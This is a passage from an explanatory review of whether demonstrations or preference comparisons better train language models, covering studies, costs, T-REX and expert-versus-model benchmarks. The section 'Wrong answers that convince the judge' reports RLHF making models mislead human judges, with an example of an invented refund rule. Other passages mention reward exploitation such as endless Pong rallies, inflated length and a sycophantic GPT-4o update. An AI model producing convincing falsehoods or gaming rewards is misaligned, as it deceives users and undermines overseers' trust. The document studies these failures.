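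| Savage and colleagues | 300 to 4,500 by physicians, exam writers or GPT-4 | The same answers, paired with automatic losers | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Physicians, reference labels, GPT-4 | DPO after SFT helps on most harder tasks |
| Kirk and colleagues | About 120,000 by Reddit users; others by text-davinci-003 | About 64,000 human choices for summaries; human choices for instructions | LLaMA 7B | GPT-4 | RLHF after SFT is better, but less varied |
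| Raghavendra and colleagues | Up to 20,000, human or synthetic | Up to 20,000 pairs, human or synthetic | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o, automatic checks | SFT alone best below 1,000 examples, a mixture best above |

The studies conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. Demonstrations do best when data are scarce or the target is one person's style. Comparisons help most when a model already writes reasonable answers and the budget is large. But several features of the experiments favor one kind of data or the other.

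In Sun and van der Schaar's tests, the demonstrations had an advantage because a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote them. The cleanest way to remove this advantage is to have the same expert produce both the demonstrations and the preference data. Raghavendra and colleagues did this for mathematics with GPT-4o, and SFT alone came close to the best mixture of the two. Mathematics has right and wrong answers, so the result may not hold for tact or tone.

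The experiments probably also favour demonstrations because they used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the main experiments. Small models have the most to gain from copying a strong one, and larger models already produce more good answers for a judge to choose from. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, direct preference training began to work on summarisation and instruction following only as models grew. None of the studies shows whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

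Bias in model judges is harder to correct for because it can go either way. Shaikh and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour text like its own, which would help any model that learned from GPT-4. It could also have hurt DITTO, which aimed to make a model sound less like a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the RLHF model benefited from a reward model trained on human choices, so the scores depend on how closely GPT-4's preferences match those people's. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human preferences and found it a good proxy, but only for their own tasks.

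No study measured what people could achieve with each method in the same amount of time. Even Raghavendra and colleagues, who matched budgets, used existing datasets or model-written data and estimated the price of human work from other sources.

### An experiment that would be fair

A fair test would give the same experts the same number of hours for each method. Suppose the shop hires 20 experienced agents. Each agent spends half the time writing replies and half comparing pairs of replies from the model. The two tasks use different prompts from the same pool. Half of the agents write first and half compare first, because writing replies may change what an agent looks for when comparing them. The hours include reading the prompt, checking the shop's rules and correcting mistakes.

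If a reply takes six minutes to write and a comparison takes 90 seconds, 400 hours would buy:

| Use of the 400 hours | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All writing | 4,000 | 0 |
| Half writing, half judging | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| One-tenth writing | 400 | 14,400 |
| All judging | 0 | 16,000 |

These times are guesses that the experiment would have to measure. If a comparison took four minutes, the last row would fall to 6,000, and the case for judging would be much weaker. The researchers should repeat the test with several budgets, because the better choice may differ between 40 hours and 4,000.

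Each kind of data also needs a training method that uses it well. The clinical study suggests that SFT alone would underrate demonstrations, so the all-writing model should then train with a method that learns a reward from them. This method could use as many of the model's own answers as the computing budget allows. For comparisons, the agents should judge replies from the current model, with new batches as it improves. Developers often collect comparisons in one batch because coordinating people is costly, so the test should include a single-batch version too.

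The choice of pairs also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues that developers who can afford a fixed number of labels should choose the pairs that will most improve the final policy. If annotators spent their time comparing nearly identical replies, the experiment would make preference data look less useful than it is. All the models should also get the same amount of computing and tuning effort.

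The question an experiment answers depends on its starting model. Starting with a model fresh from pre-training would show whether alignment needs preference comparisons at all, while starting with one that already follows instructions would show whether a company adapting it to its own customers needs to collect more comparisons. The answers could differ, and most organisations face the second question.

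Other agents should then judge the finished models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. These judges shouldn't be the people who chose the training pairs, since the models that learned from comparisons may have picked up those people's taste. The test should include problems that never appeared in training, collect several replies to each prompt to measure variety, and check whether the rules allow what each reply offers. It should also report results with reply length held equal.

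Detecting a small difference between two models takes many judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time rather than 50%, researchers need about 780 independent comparisons. They should also train each model more than once, because two runs on the same data can produce different results.

Collecting the data for all four rows of the table separately would cost $48,000 at the $30 an hour that Shaikh and colleagues paid their participants, or $320,000 with physicians at $200 an hour.

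## Whether a model can become better than its demonstrators

In most experiments so far, a strong model wrote demonstrations for a much weaker one, so the weaker model had plenty to gain from copying. Critics of demonstrations argue that the gains stop once the model matches its demonstrator, because it then has nothing left to learn by imitation. Defenders, including Sun and van der Schaar, reply that developers can infer a reward from the demonstrations and then train the model to outperform them.

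Part of the disagreement is about what "better than the demonstrator" means. A policy can fairly easily beat an expert's average reply. In the earlier three-reply example, the shop's agent offers store credit (reply C, worth 4 points) 84% of the time, but her weaker replies lower her average to about 3.6. A policy that optimised the same reward with $\beta = 0.25$ would write C nearly every time and average 4.0, because it is more consistent than she is.

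Beating the expert's best reply is much harder. The choice model behind inverse reinforcement learning gives a low score to anything she never writes, so optimising for that score doesn't push the model towards replies better than her best.

### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed T-REX, a method designed to outperform the best demonstration. They argue that the usual inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor policy. A reward of zero for everything would meet that requirement, since all behaviour would tie for best. But if someone ranks one demonstration above another, the zero reward no longer fits, and the algorithm has to learn a reward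 for something the better demonstration has more of.

Suppose a customer has three problems, and a trainee has written replies that solve none, one and two of them. If a supervisor ranks the replies by how many problems they solve, a reward model can learn that solving more problems is better. It will then score a reply that solves all three higher than anything the trainee wrote. Without the ranking, a model could learn from the replies only that solving about one problem is normal.

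T-REX gives each moment $s$ of a demonstration $\tau$ a reward $r(s)$ and adds these up. For every pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the totals as scores. A ranking of 12 demonstrations contains 66 pairs, and T-REX gets thousands of training examples from them by comparing short clips. It then trains a policy on the learned reward with PPO.

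Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. The demonstrator in each was a partly trained program, recorded at 12 stages of its training, and the researchers ranked the recordings by their true scores. They hid the score display from the reward model. These are the results for five of the games:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
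| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. An inverse method that uses a discriminator and no ranking beat the average demonstration in only one game, although it learned from better demonstrations. In tests with simulated robots running forwards, T-REX went further than its demonstrators with two of the three bodies, at every level of demonstration quality. With the third body, a four-legged "ant", it did worse than the demonstrator in one of two tests.

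Extrapolation can go wrong in several ways. In Hero, the policy scored zero. In Pong, the reward model learned to give high reward to long games that neither side won clearly, similar to the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues had seen. The huge Q\*bert score came from a trick for making an enemy jump off the edge, which appears in none of the demonstrations. That result was due more to luck than to the method, because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly in that game.

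The task was harder with human rankings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the recordings, and between 63% and 88% of their pairwise rankings were correct. Using these rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test, people new to the games gave the demonstrations, and the researchers again ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best human player in three of five games.

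Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot demonstrations by when they were produced, assuming that a learner improves over time. This worked about as well on most tasks and needed no judge. Sun and van der Schaar make a similar assumption when they use a discriminator to reward answers typical of the model after SFT over those typical of the model before it. A shop could treat an agent's replies from her sixth month as better than those from her first, but this would reward worse replies if she had become curt.

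T-REX is good evidence that a policy can outperform its demonstrators, but it relies on ranked demonstrations, and ranking is a comparative judgement. The result therefore supports combining the two kinds of data more than using demonstrations alone. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language. A better run in a game usually contains more of something, such as distance or points, but few qualities of a reply are worth increasing without limit. When Wiliński and colleagues froze a reward that favoured longer answers, their policy's answers became nearly three times as long.

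### Did SFT pass GPT-4?

Sun and van der Schaar report a case in which plain SFT seemed to be enough for a model to outperform its demonstrator. On harmful requests, the model trained on GPT-4's answers scored higher than GPT-4. But according to a footnote, GPT-4 refused or filtered some of the test prompts.

Filter messages could explain the result. Suppose GPT-4's real answers average 2.5 on the reward model's scale, and one prompt in ten produces only a filter message, which scores −1. GPT-4's overall average is then 2.15. A policy that averages 2.3 would appear to be better than GPT-4, even if GPT-4 wrote the better answer on every prompt it answered. The same filter had already removed many of the training prompts. The claim should be tested on only the prompts GPT-4 answered. A second test should check the refusals, because refusing may be the right response to a harmful request.

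### How often experts still write better answers

A ceiling set by human experts matters little if models are far below it, as they were in 2022. To measure the remaining distance for office work, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work, which took them an average of seven hours per task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared that work with a model's without being told which was which.

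In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's work was better than GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. This share is uncertain because human graders in the original study agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

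Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval, which means Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took about half as many steps per task. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how either model compares with experts.

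GDPval probably understates what experts can add. Its prompts contain all the information a task needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Its experts also worked without AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared an open model, GLM 5.2, with experts working alone and experts using AI on the 220 tasks. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts using AI only about half as often as it did those working alone. A language model judged these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 that the researchers checked. Experts may therefore remain useful demonstrators for longer if they use AI.

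Models do much worse when they have to find the relevant facts themselves. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long assignments in 11 fields. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model works on a mock company takeover and has about 2,000 files to search. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the assignments. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report, says that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Neither report gives a score for human professionals, so we can't tell from them how far ahead professionals are.

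In medicine, doctors have lost most of their lead over models in writing answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports on HealthBench, a 2025 test that OpenAI built with 262 doctors. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade answers. Doctors who wrote answers without help scored lowest. They could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models' unedited answers outscored the doctors'. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favour models.

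A harder version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and about a third of them come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians | 59.0 |
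| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it, but a study from outside this series of tests offers similar evidence. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), doctors compared diagnostic discussions by a system called CaBot with those expert physicians had given for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They rated CaBot's higher on all four measures, including the quality of the diagnosis and the accuracy of the citations. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because they took the better discussion to be the human one.

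Doctors can still contribute as judges and editors. Doctors developed HealthBench's marking criteria, but their colleagues' answers fell short of them, an example of how checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised model-written answers to patients' questions. They deleted material from 39 answers and replaced some in 27, but added content to only 14. Deleting an unnecessary warning shows a fault in the model's answer more directly than writing a new answer would.

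Experts still have the clearest lead over models in long legal and financial assignments where the facts are scattered, and in work that depends on unwritten knowledge. Their lead is small in self-contained office documents and has largely disappeared in written answers to medical questions.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Comparisons are also limited by the judge's ability to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward not designed to encourage deception, makes this harder. Over 150 hours of human study, it compared people's judgments of whether a model's answers were correct with the known solutions, before and after RLHF. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

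This can happen simply because training removes the mistakes that judges notice. Suppose the shop's policy gives a correct reply 60% of the time, an obviously wrong one 30% of the time, and in the other 10% invents a plausible rule that a hospital stay extends the refund period. A hurried judge scores the invented rule as highly as a correct reply, three points above an obvious mistake. With $\beta = 1$, optimisation produces these shares:

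| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 84% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 2% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 14% |

The replies are more accurate overall, but the judge now accepts 87% of the wrong ones, up from 25%. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the judge scores the invented rule one point higher than the truth because it is kinder to the customer, the share of correct replies falls to 45%.

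Showing judges the evidence doesn't remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and rated whether each source supported it before they could change their own answer. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. This wasn't an RLHF study, but judges who supply training data face the same difficulty, and reward models learn from the judges' mistakes.

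Demonstrations avoid this failure because the expert writes the answer before any policy has learned to please her. However, a policy can still learn to fool a discriminator trained on those demonstrations.

### Choosing data by the model's level

Demonstrations quickly become less valuable as the model approaches the expert's level. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours. The expert's work was better than that of the best 2025 model 52% of the time, so experts would need about 13 hours of writing, on average, to produce one demonstration that improved on the model's own answer. With GPT-5.5, they would need about 46 hours. Graders would also need more than an hour per comparison to determine which answers were better.

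When the model is below the expert's level, this drawback is still small, and a demonstration can show the model something it rarely or never does. It then makes sense to start with SFT and, if demonstrations are scarce, to follow it with a reward inferred from the same demonstrations. T-REX suggests also asking the experts to rank their answers, since ranking takes little extra work and shows which answers should get a higher reward.

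When the model and the expert are about equally good, experts get more from their time by correcting the model's drafts. Each correction supplies both a demonstration (the edited answer) and a comparison in which the edited answer is preferred to the draft. If the expert has only changed the wording to suit her taste, the developer should leave the comparison out.

When the model is better than the expert, SFT on her answers can make it worse, because the loss pulls the model towards her answer even where its own was better. Comparisons can still improve the model as long as she can recognise the better answer. Once she can't, training on more of her choices will reinforce whatever convinces her, and developers need another way to check answers. Where no program can verify an answer, judges need more time and independent evidence.

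Within one task, a model can be better than its demonstrators at one part, equal to them at another, and worse at a third. The shop's model may write more clearly than any of the agents, apply the printed refund rules as well as they do, and miss the exceptions that the manager always makes for hospital stays. The shop would do best to collect demonstrations of the exceptions and comparisons of the wording, and to check the refund dates with a program.

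## Where demonstrations are the more realistic source, and where they are not

A shop that wants to train a model may already have thousands of its agents' replies on file but no comparisons between them. Sun argues more generally that preference data often don't exist until someone pays annotators or uses a model to produce them, and that demonstrations are easier to obtain in real applications. How far this holds depends on the field. Existing records may be private or leave out the reasons for a decision, and they include mistakes as well as good work.

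### Work that leaves a record

Sun and van der Schaar name two fields where demonstrations already exist, though they didn't test their method on either. In medicine, health records contain diagnoses and prescriptions, and in customer service, companies keep conversations between expert agents and customers.

Clinical notes are a realistic source of demonstrations. When a doctor writes a discharge summary, the hospital already has the test results and daily notes she worked from, so it has both the prompt and the answer. In the clinical comparison by Savage and colleagues, SFT improved such summaries a little, and DPO after SFT improved them a little more.

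Prescriptions are harder to learn from. The record shows which drug a doctor chose, but often omits that the usual drug was out of stock or that the patient had refused it. A model trained on the record would learn the choice without the reason. The record also doesn't show whether another drug would have worked better. Other doctors could judge that, but they would need most of the patient's history.

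Privacy rules restrict both demonstrations and preference data. PhysioNet distributes medical research data, including MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records. According to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), the agreement researchers sign prohibits sharing the records with third parties, including by sending them to an online model to write demonstrations or judge answers. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. The licence also limits the data to scientific research, so a company couldn't use the records to train a commercial product.

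A doctor's final note is also not always the doctor's best work. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared notes that an AI system drafted from conversations with patients with the versions clinicians finalised. Clinicians mostly shortened and reorganised the drafts, and they left some almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that workload may partly explain how much clinicians edited. An unchanged note may mean that the draft was good or that the clinician had no time to improve it, and SFT would train the model to imitate it in either case.

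Customer-service transcripts have the same weakness, and they can be out of date. If the shop shortened its store-credit period from 90 days to 60 last year, its older replies teach the wrong rule. Many transcripts also leave out information the agent used. An agent who writes "Your parcel arrived on 3 May" has looked up the date in another system, so the developers would have to add the order record to the prompt.

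Companies can remove many of the bad replies cheaply. Suppose 10% of the shop's old replies break its current rules, and a program that checks dates and amounts catches four out of five of them without rejecting any good ones. After the shop deletes those, about 2% of the remaining replies break the rules. Supervisors could spend their time on faults the program can't detect, such as rudeness. Customers' ratings could help too, but they often reflect whether the customer got the refund rather than how well the agent replied.

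Agents that operate software need a different kind of record, such as what employees clicked and typed to issue a refund in the shop's order system. A model probably needs some of these records at the start, because it may never find the refund page by itself. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time.

A recording shows a click but not what the employee was looking for, and a new screen layout can make the recording useless. Verma's search experiments suggest another limit, because many of his experts searched again after poor results but the model that copied them didn't. Recordings may also capture passwords and customers' addresses, so the shop would do better to record employees on a test copy of the system, where the model could then practise. Once the model sometimes succeeds, a program can check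 whether the right amount went to the right customer, which is faster than asking someone to watch two recordings and choose.

### One writer, several audiences and small languages

Demonstrations are the obvious choice for teaching a model one user's writing style. The user has already written hundreds of emails, and nobody else can judge reliably whether a draft sounds like her. In the DITTO experiment, four emails worked better than several hundred comparisons. Her sent mail includes hurried one-line replies, but she can pick out ten messages she likes in a few minutes. The messages she was answering belong partly to the people who sent them, which is a reason to train the model on her own computer.

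When one model serves several audiences, developers need to know whom each example was meant for. PARED used separate demonstrations for adults and children. Writers familiar with children can demonstrate the right vocabulary, while an adult judge has to guess which of two explanations a child would follow. Children could compare the explanations themselves, but a developer would need their parents' consent. Comparisons work well for audiences that can judge for themselves, such as the shop's trade customers. But if the shop pools their choices with everyone else's, a single reward model will mostly learn the larger group's preferences.

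For languages with few annotators, the choice between demonstrations and preferences depends on how well the model already writes the language. If both of the model's answers are ungrammatical, picking the better one teaches it little about correct grammar. A native speaker who writes an answer supplies grammar, idiom and local knowledge. Developers can also have a model translate English demonstrations, which is cheap but carries over English phrasing and assumptions. Native speakers can then correct the translations, which takes less time than writing new answers.

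Pay may also affect who does this work, since good writers have little reason to accept very low rates. The Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, describes a company that promised at least €26 an hour for labeling data in Swedish, while workers elsewhere reported earning as little as €3.

### Users' edits

A product that drafts text for its users can collect both kinds of data at once. Suppose the shop's model drafts reply B, and the agent changes "ask a manager whether an exception is possible" to "give you store credit for the full price" before sending it. As with an expert's corrections, the edited reply is both a demonstration and a reply preferred to the draft. The share of words she replaced also gives a rough score for the draft, where lower is better. Here she replaced eight of 24 words, so the score is 0.33.

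The two replies differ only where the agent objected, so they show what she disliked more clearly than a judge's choice between two unrelated replies. The size of the edit is a cruder signal, since correcting a wrong deadline may take one word while softening the tone may take twenty.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when each way of training on user edits is best. SFT on edited replies teaches the model to write what users leave after editing, which may still be far from what they want. Misra and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about users, that editing reduces the total variation distance between the drafts and the ideal policy to at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible answer. Total variation is the largest difference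 between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers.

If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.7$, the edited answers are at most 0.24 away. If users fix only a little, say $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is 0.72, and more edits can't guarantee that SFT does better. Developers could repeat the process, training on edits to each new model's drafts. With perfect training, ten rounds at $\gamma = 0.1$ would lower the bound to 0.28.

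The bound for DPO doesn't depend on $\gamma$, because DPO uses only the direction of the change, but the bound does require the drafts to cover the kinds of answer that matter. Misra and colleagues also show that the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower edit costs acting as higher scores, if users are more likely to edit towards better answers in a certain proportion.

They tested these predictions with simulated users. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, had hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting, and edited the drafts of Llama 3.1 8B to fit them. One kind of user applied every preference each time, while the other applied a random few. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each. They then measured how much a user who applied every preference had to change the trained models' drafts. A cost of 0 means no changes:

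| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited answer over draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT on partially edited summaries achieved almost nothing, as the theory predicts. DPO did better with partial edits, but on fully edited summaries it left the model worse than before. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may be part of the reason, although the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. Using both losses gave by far the best summaries but brought almost no improvement on emails with partial edits. It was safer to train several models and let a simple algorithm shift users towards the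 one they edited least. Misra and colleagues haven't tested any of this with real people, who may stop editing once a draft is good enough.

Developers also have to decide whose edits to learn from. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates clinicians' edits to AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays into two kinds. Some are edits most clinicians would make, such as adding a consultation the draft left out or naming the antibiotics a patient received. Others reflect one clinician's style or preferred level of detail. A hospital could train a shared model on the common edits and use the personal ones only for each clinician's own version.

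### Where comparisons are easier to get

Comparisons have an advantage when there is no correct answer to demonstrate. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of deciding which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. A poet can write a demonstration, but her poem is one of many good ones, and SFT would push the model towards her words.

Open-ended chat has few ready demonstrations because no one's job was to answer strangers' questions of every kind. LIMA's developers had to assemble theirs from forums and their own writing. Logs from today's chatbots are plentiful, but models wrote the answers, so the answers are more useful as material to compare than as expert examples. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

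Products with many users can collect preference data from ordinary use. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers side by side, and image generators usually offer several pictures to choose from. If the shop's chatbot handled a million conversations each month and showed two replies in 1% of them, it could collect up to 10,000 comparisons a month without paying annotators. Many products ask only for a thumbs up or down on one answer, and some training methods can use these ratings without pairs.

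In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from less deliberate reactions. Baidu Search showed a model's answer at the top of its results and recorded how many people viewed, clicked, liked or disliked it. The researchers sampled about 100,000 records, each with a query, an answer and the reactions. Most records couldn't supply comparisons between answers, because many searches happen only once and the user sees only one answer.

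The developers gave the policy a query together with a description of the reactions its answer should get. A discriminator scored how closely the query, answer and reactions resembled a real record from the log, and that score was the reward. Poorly received answers were also useful, because the policy could learn from them what an unpopular answer looks like. In deployment, the developers always asked the policy for an answer with the best reactions.

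Human raters found this about as good as RLHF on the same 13-billion-parameter model. When the researchers added it after RLHF, the resulting model won 19% of comparisons with the RLHF model, lost 6% and tied the rest, but there was no significant gain with GPT-4 as the judge. Matching RLHF was also a weak test in this study, because human raters didn't find RLHF significantly better than the SFT model it started from, although GPT-4 chose RLHF 71% of the time. The most convincing result is therefore that training on users' reactions improved a model already trained on hired annotators' choices.

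Reactions are an indirect measure of quality. People click on confusing answers as well as helpful ones, and most never press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users also judge replies without knowing everything the business knows. The customer with the headphones would probably like a reply that promised a full refund, and only the shop would know that the promise was false. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the risk of relying too much on user approval.

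### What the data cost

Zeng and colleagues write that demonstrations are typically more expensive than comparisons. This is compatible with Sun and van der Schaar's objection to the cost of repeated comparisons, because the first claim is about the cost of a dataset and the second is about the cost of renewing one.

Published times and prices for collecting this data vary widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to record a preference, but about six minutes when they also explained their reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took 419 seconds. Writing can take far longer. In a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), workers spent several hours on each task, which included writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a list of criteria for judging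 it.

The next table converts these times into labour costs at two rates that Dagens PS reports: $31 an hour for an average AI trainer and $111 for the average expert at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. It assumes three hours for the longest task:

| Task | Time | At $31 an hour | At $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a preference | 57 seconds | $0.49 | $1.76 |
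| Record a preference and explain it | 6 minutes | $3.10 | $11.10 |
| Choose between two long, difficult answers | 7 minutes | $3.61 | $12.92 |
| Write a prompt, an ideal answer and criteria | 3 hours | $93 | $333 |

These figures exclude the supplier's fee, checking and rejected work, but they still fit Lambert's estimate of $1 to more than $10 for each human preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, with each pair taking ten seconds to five minutes to label.

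Zeng and colleagues are right when experts have to write the answers from scratch. If the shop needs 10,000 examples, writing replies at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, while making comparisons at 57 seconds each would take 158. The gap is similar for long professional work such as the GDPval tasks.

Sun and van der Schaar are right when comparisons need frequent renewal. By the seventh round of 10,000, judging would have taken 1,108 hours, more than writing the replies once. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, counts 14 stages in the data collection for Llama 2, which would bring the total to about 2,200 hours. Sun and van der Schaar are also right from the first round if the replies already exist. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds checking each reply would have 10,000 demonstrations after 83 hours. These hours don't show which data would produce the better model, because 10,000 comparisons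 may not be as useful for training as 10,000 demonstrations.

Renewing preference data also takes time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about a month, and the policy could change a good deal in that time. Lambert says a small contract for human preferences costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early data, and the rest goes out of date if their training system isn't ready. He adds that buying written demonstrations is less rushed.

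Two methods make new comparisons faster or cheaper to collect. In the study of long answers, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took 455 seconds instead of 419. The researchers turned each disliked passage into an extra pair, so one session produced 10.4 pairs on average, or one for every 44 seconds of work. The second method uses a model as the judge. Lambert puts the cost at less than one cent per prompt, so a new round of 10,000 comparisons would cost under $100. At that price, the model's biases are a stronger objection to repeated querying than the cost.

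### Checks, written principles and rubrics

For some tasks, developers now rely mainly on other sources. One is the automatic checks they use for much mathematics and code.

When no program can check the answer, a model can judge it against written principles. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a list of principles both to revise demonstrations and to choose between answers. The publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on synthetic data gives a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisier but less biased than model-made ones.

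This difference affects how to spend a budget. Suppose each human judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is right 92% of the time. If a model judge prefers confident wrong answers, asking it 11 times won't correct that bias. Lambert reports that the best mixture of human and model judgments in recent studies sends the hard cases to people and most of the others to a model.

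Experts can also write down what makes an answer good. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually for one prompt, that a model then uses to score answers. For the customer with the headphones, an agent might write:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Offers store credit | 5 |
| Doesn't promise a refund to the card | 4 |
| Acknowledges the hospital stay | 2 |
| Offers to send a return label | 1 |

The curt reply A scores 4, the sympathetic reply B scores 6, and the agent's own reply scores 12. The rubric covers the store credit, as her demonstration did, and separates what matters from her choice of words. But the scoring model can misread a reply, and a policy can learn to satisfy each criterion in ways the agent wouldn't accept, such as offering credit while making the customer feel like a nuisance.

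Rubrics are expensive to write, but a model can use one to score many answers cheaply. Three hours at $45 an hour, the lowest rate advertised in the Chinese report, comes to $135. If a model then scored 10,000 answers to that prompt at under a cent each, the total cost, including the writing, would be less than 2.4 cents per answer. But those answers would all be to one prompt, so developers need rubrics for many prompts.

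The workers in that report produced the prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric together. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to set such standards for work like financial analysis and advertising copy. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer.

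Finding questions that a model can't answer has become a large part of the job. One mathematician told reporters that he wrote problems he expected no model to solve for two years, but ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. Lambert likewise lists prompts, along with tasks at the limit of what models can do, as the main things companies now buy from people besides preferences.

Experts also still judge models' output. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes Mercor's contractors reviewing and criticising it, with dermatologists earning up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Advertised rates for similar work vary widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another for work in law, medicine and finance.

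High pay doesn't guarantee careful work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that one client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay from anyone who went over it. An expert under that pressure may write a shorter answer, skip a criterion or choose the reply that looks better at a glance. Developers who buy data therefore need to check the experts' working conditions as well as their qualifications.

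| Situation | Better source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Existing notes, with clinicians' edits to drafts | Hospitals already hold the prompts and answers, and privacy rules limit who can see them |
| Prescriptions | Doctors' judgements, with records as a start | Records often leave out the reason for the choice |
| Customer service | Past replies, checked against current rules | Replies are plentiful but include errors and old policies |
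| One person's style | That person's own writing and edits | Few examples are enough, and nobody else can judge well |
| Agents that operate software | Recorded actions, then automatic checks | The model needs a first success, and a program can verify the result |
| Languages with few annotators | Answers written or corrected by native speakers | Choosing between two poor answers teaches little |
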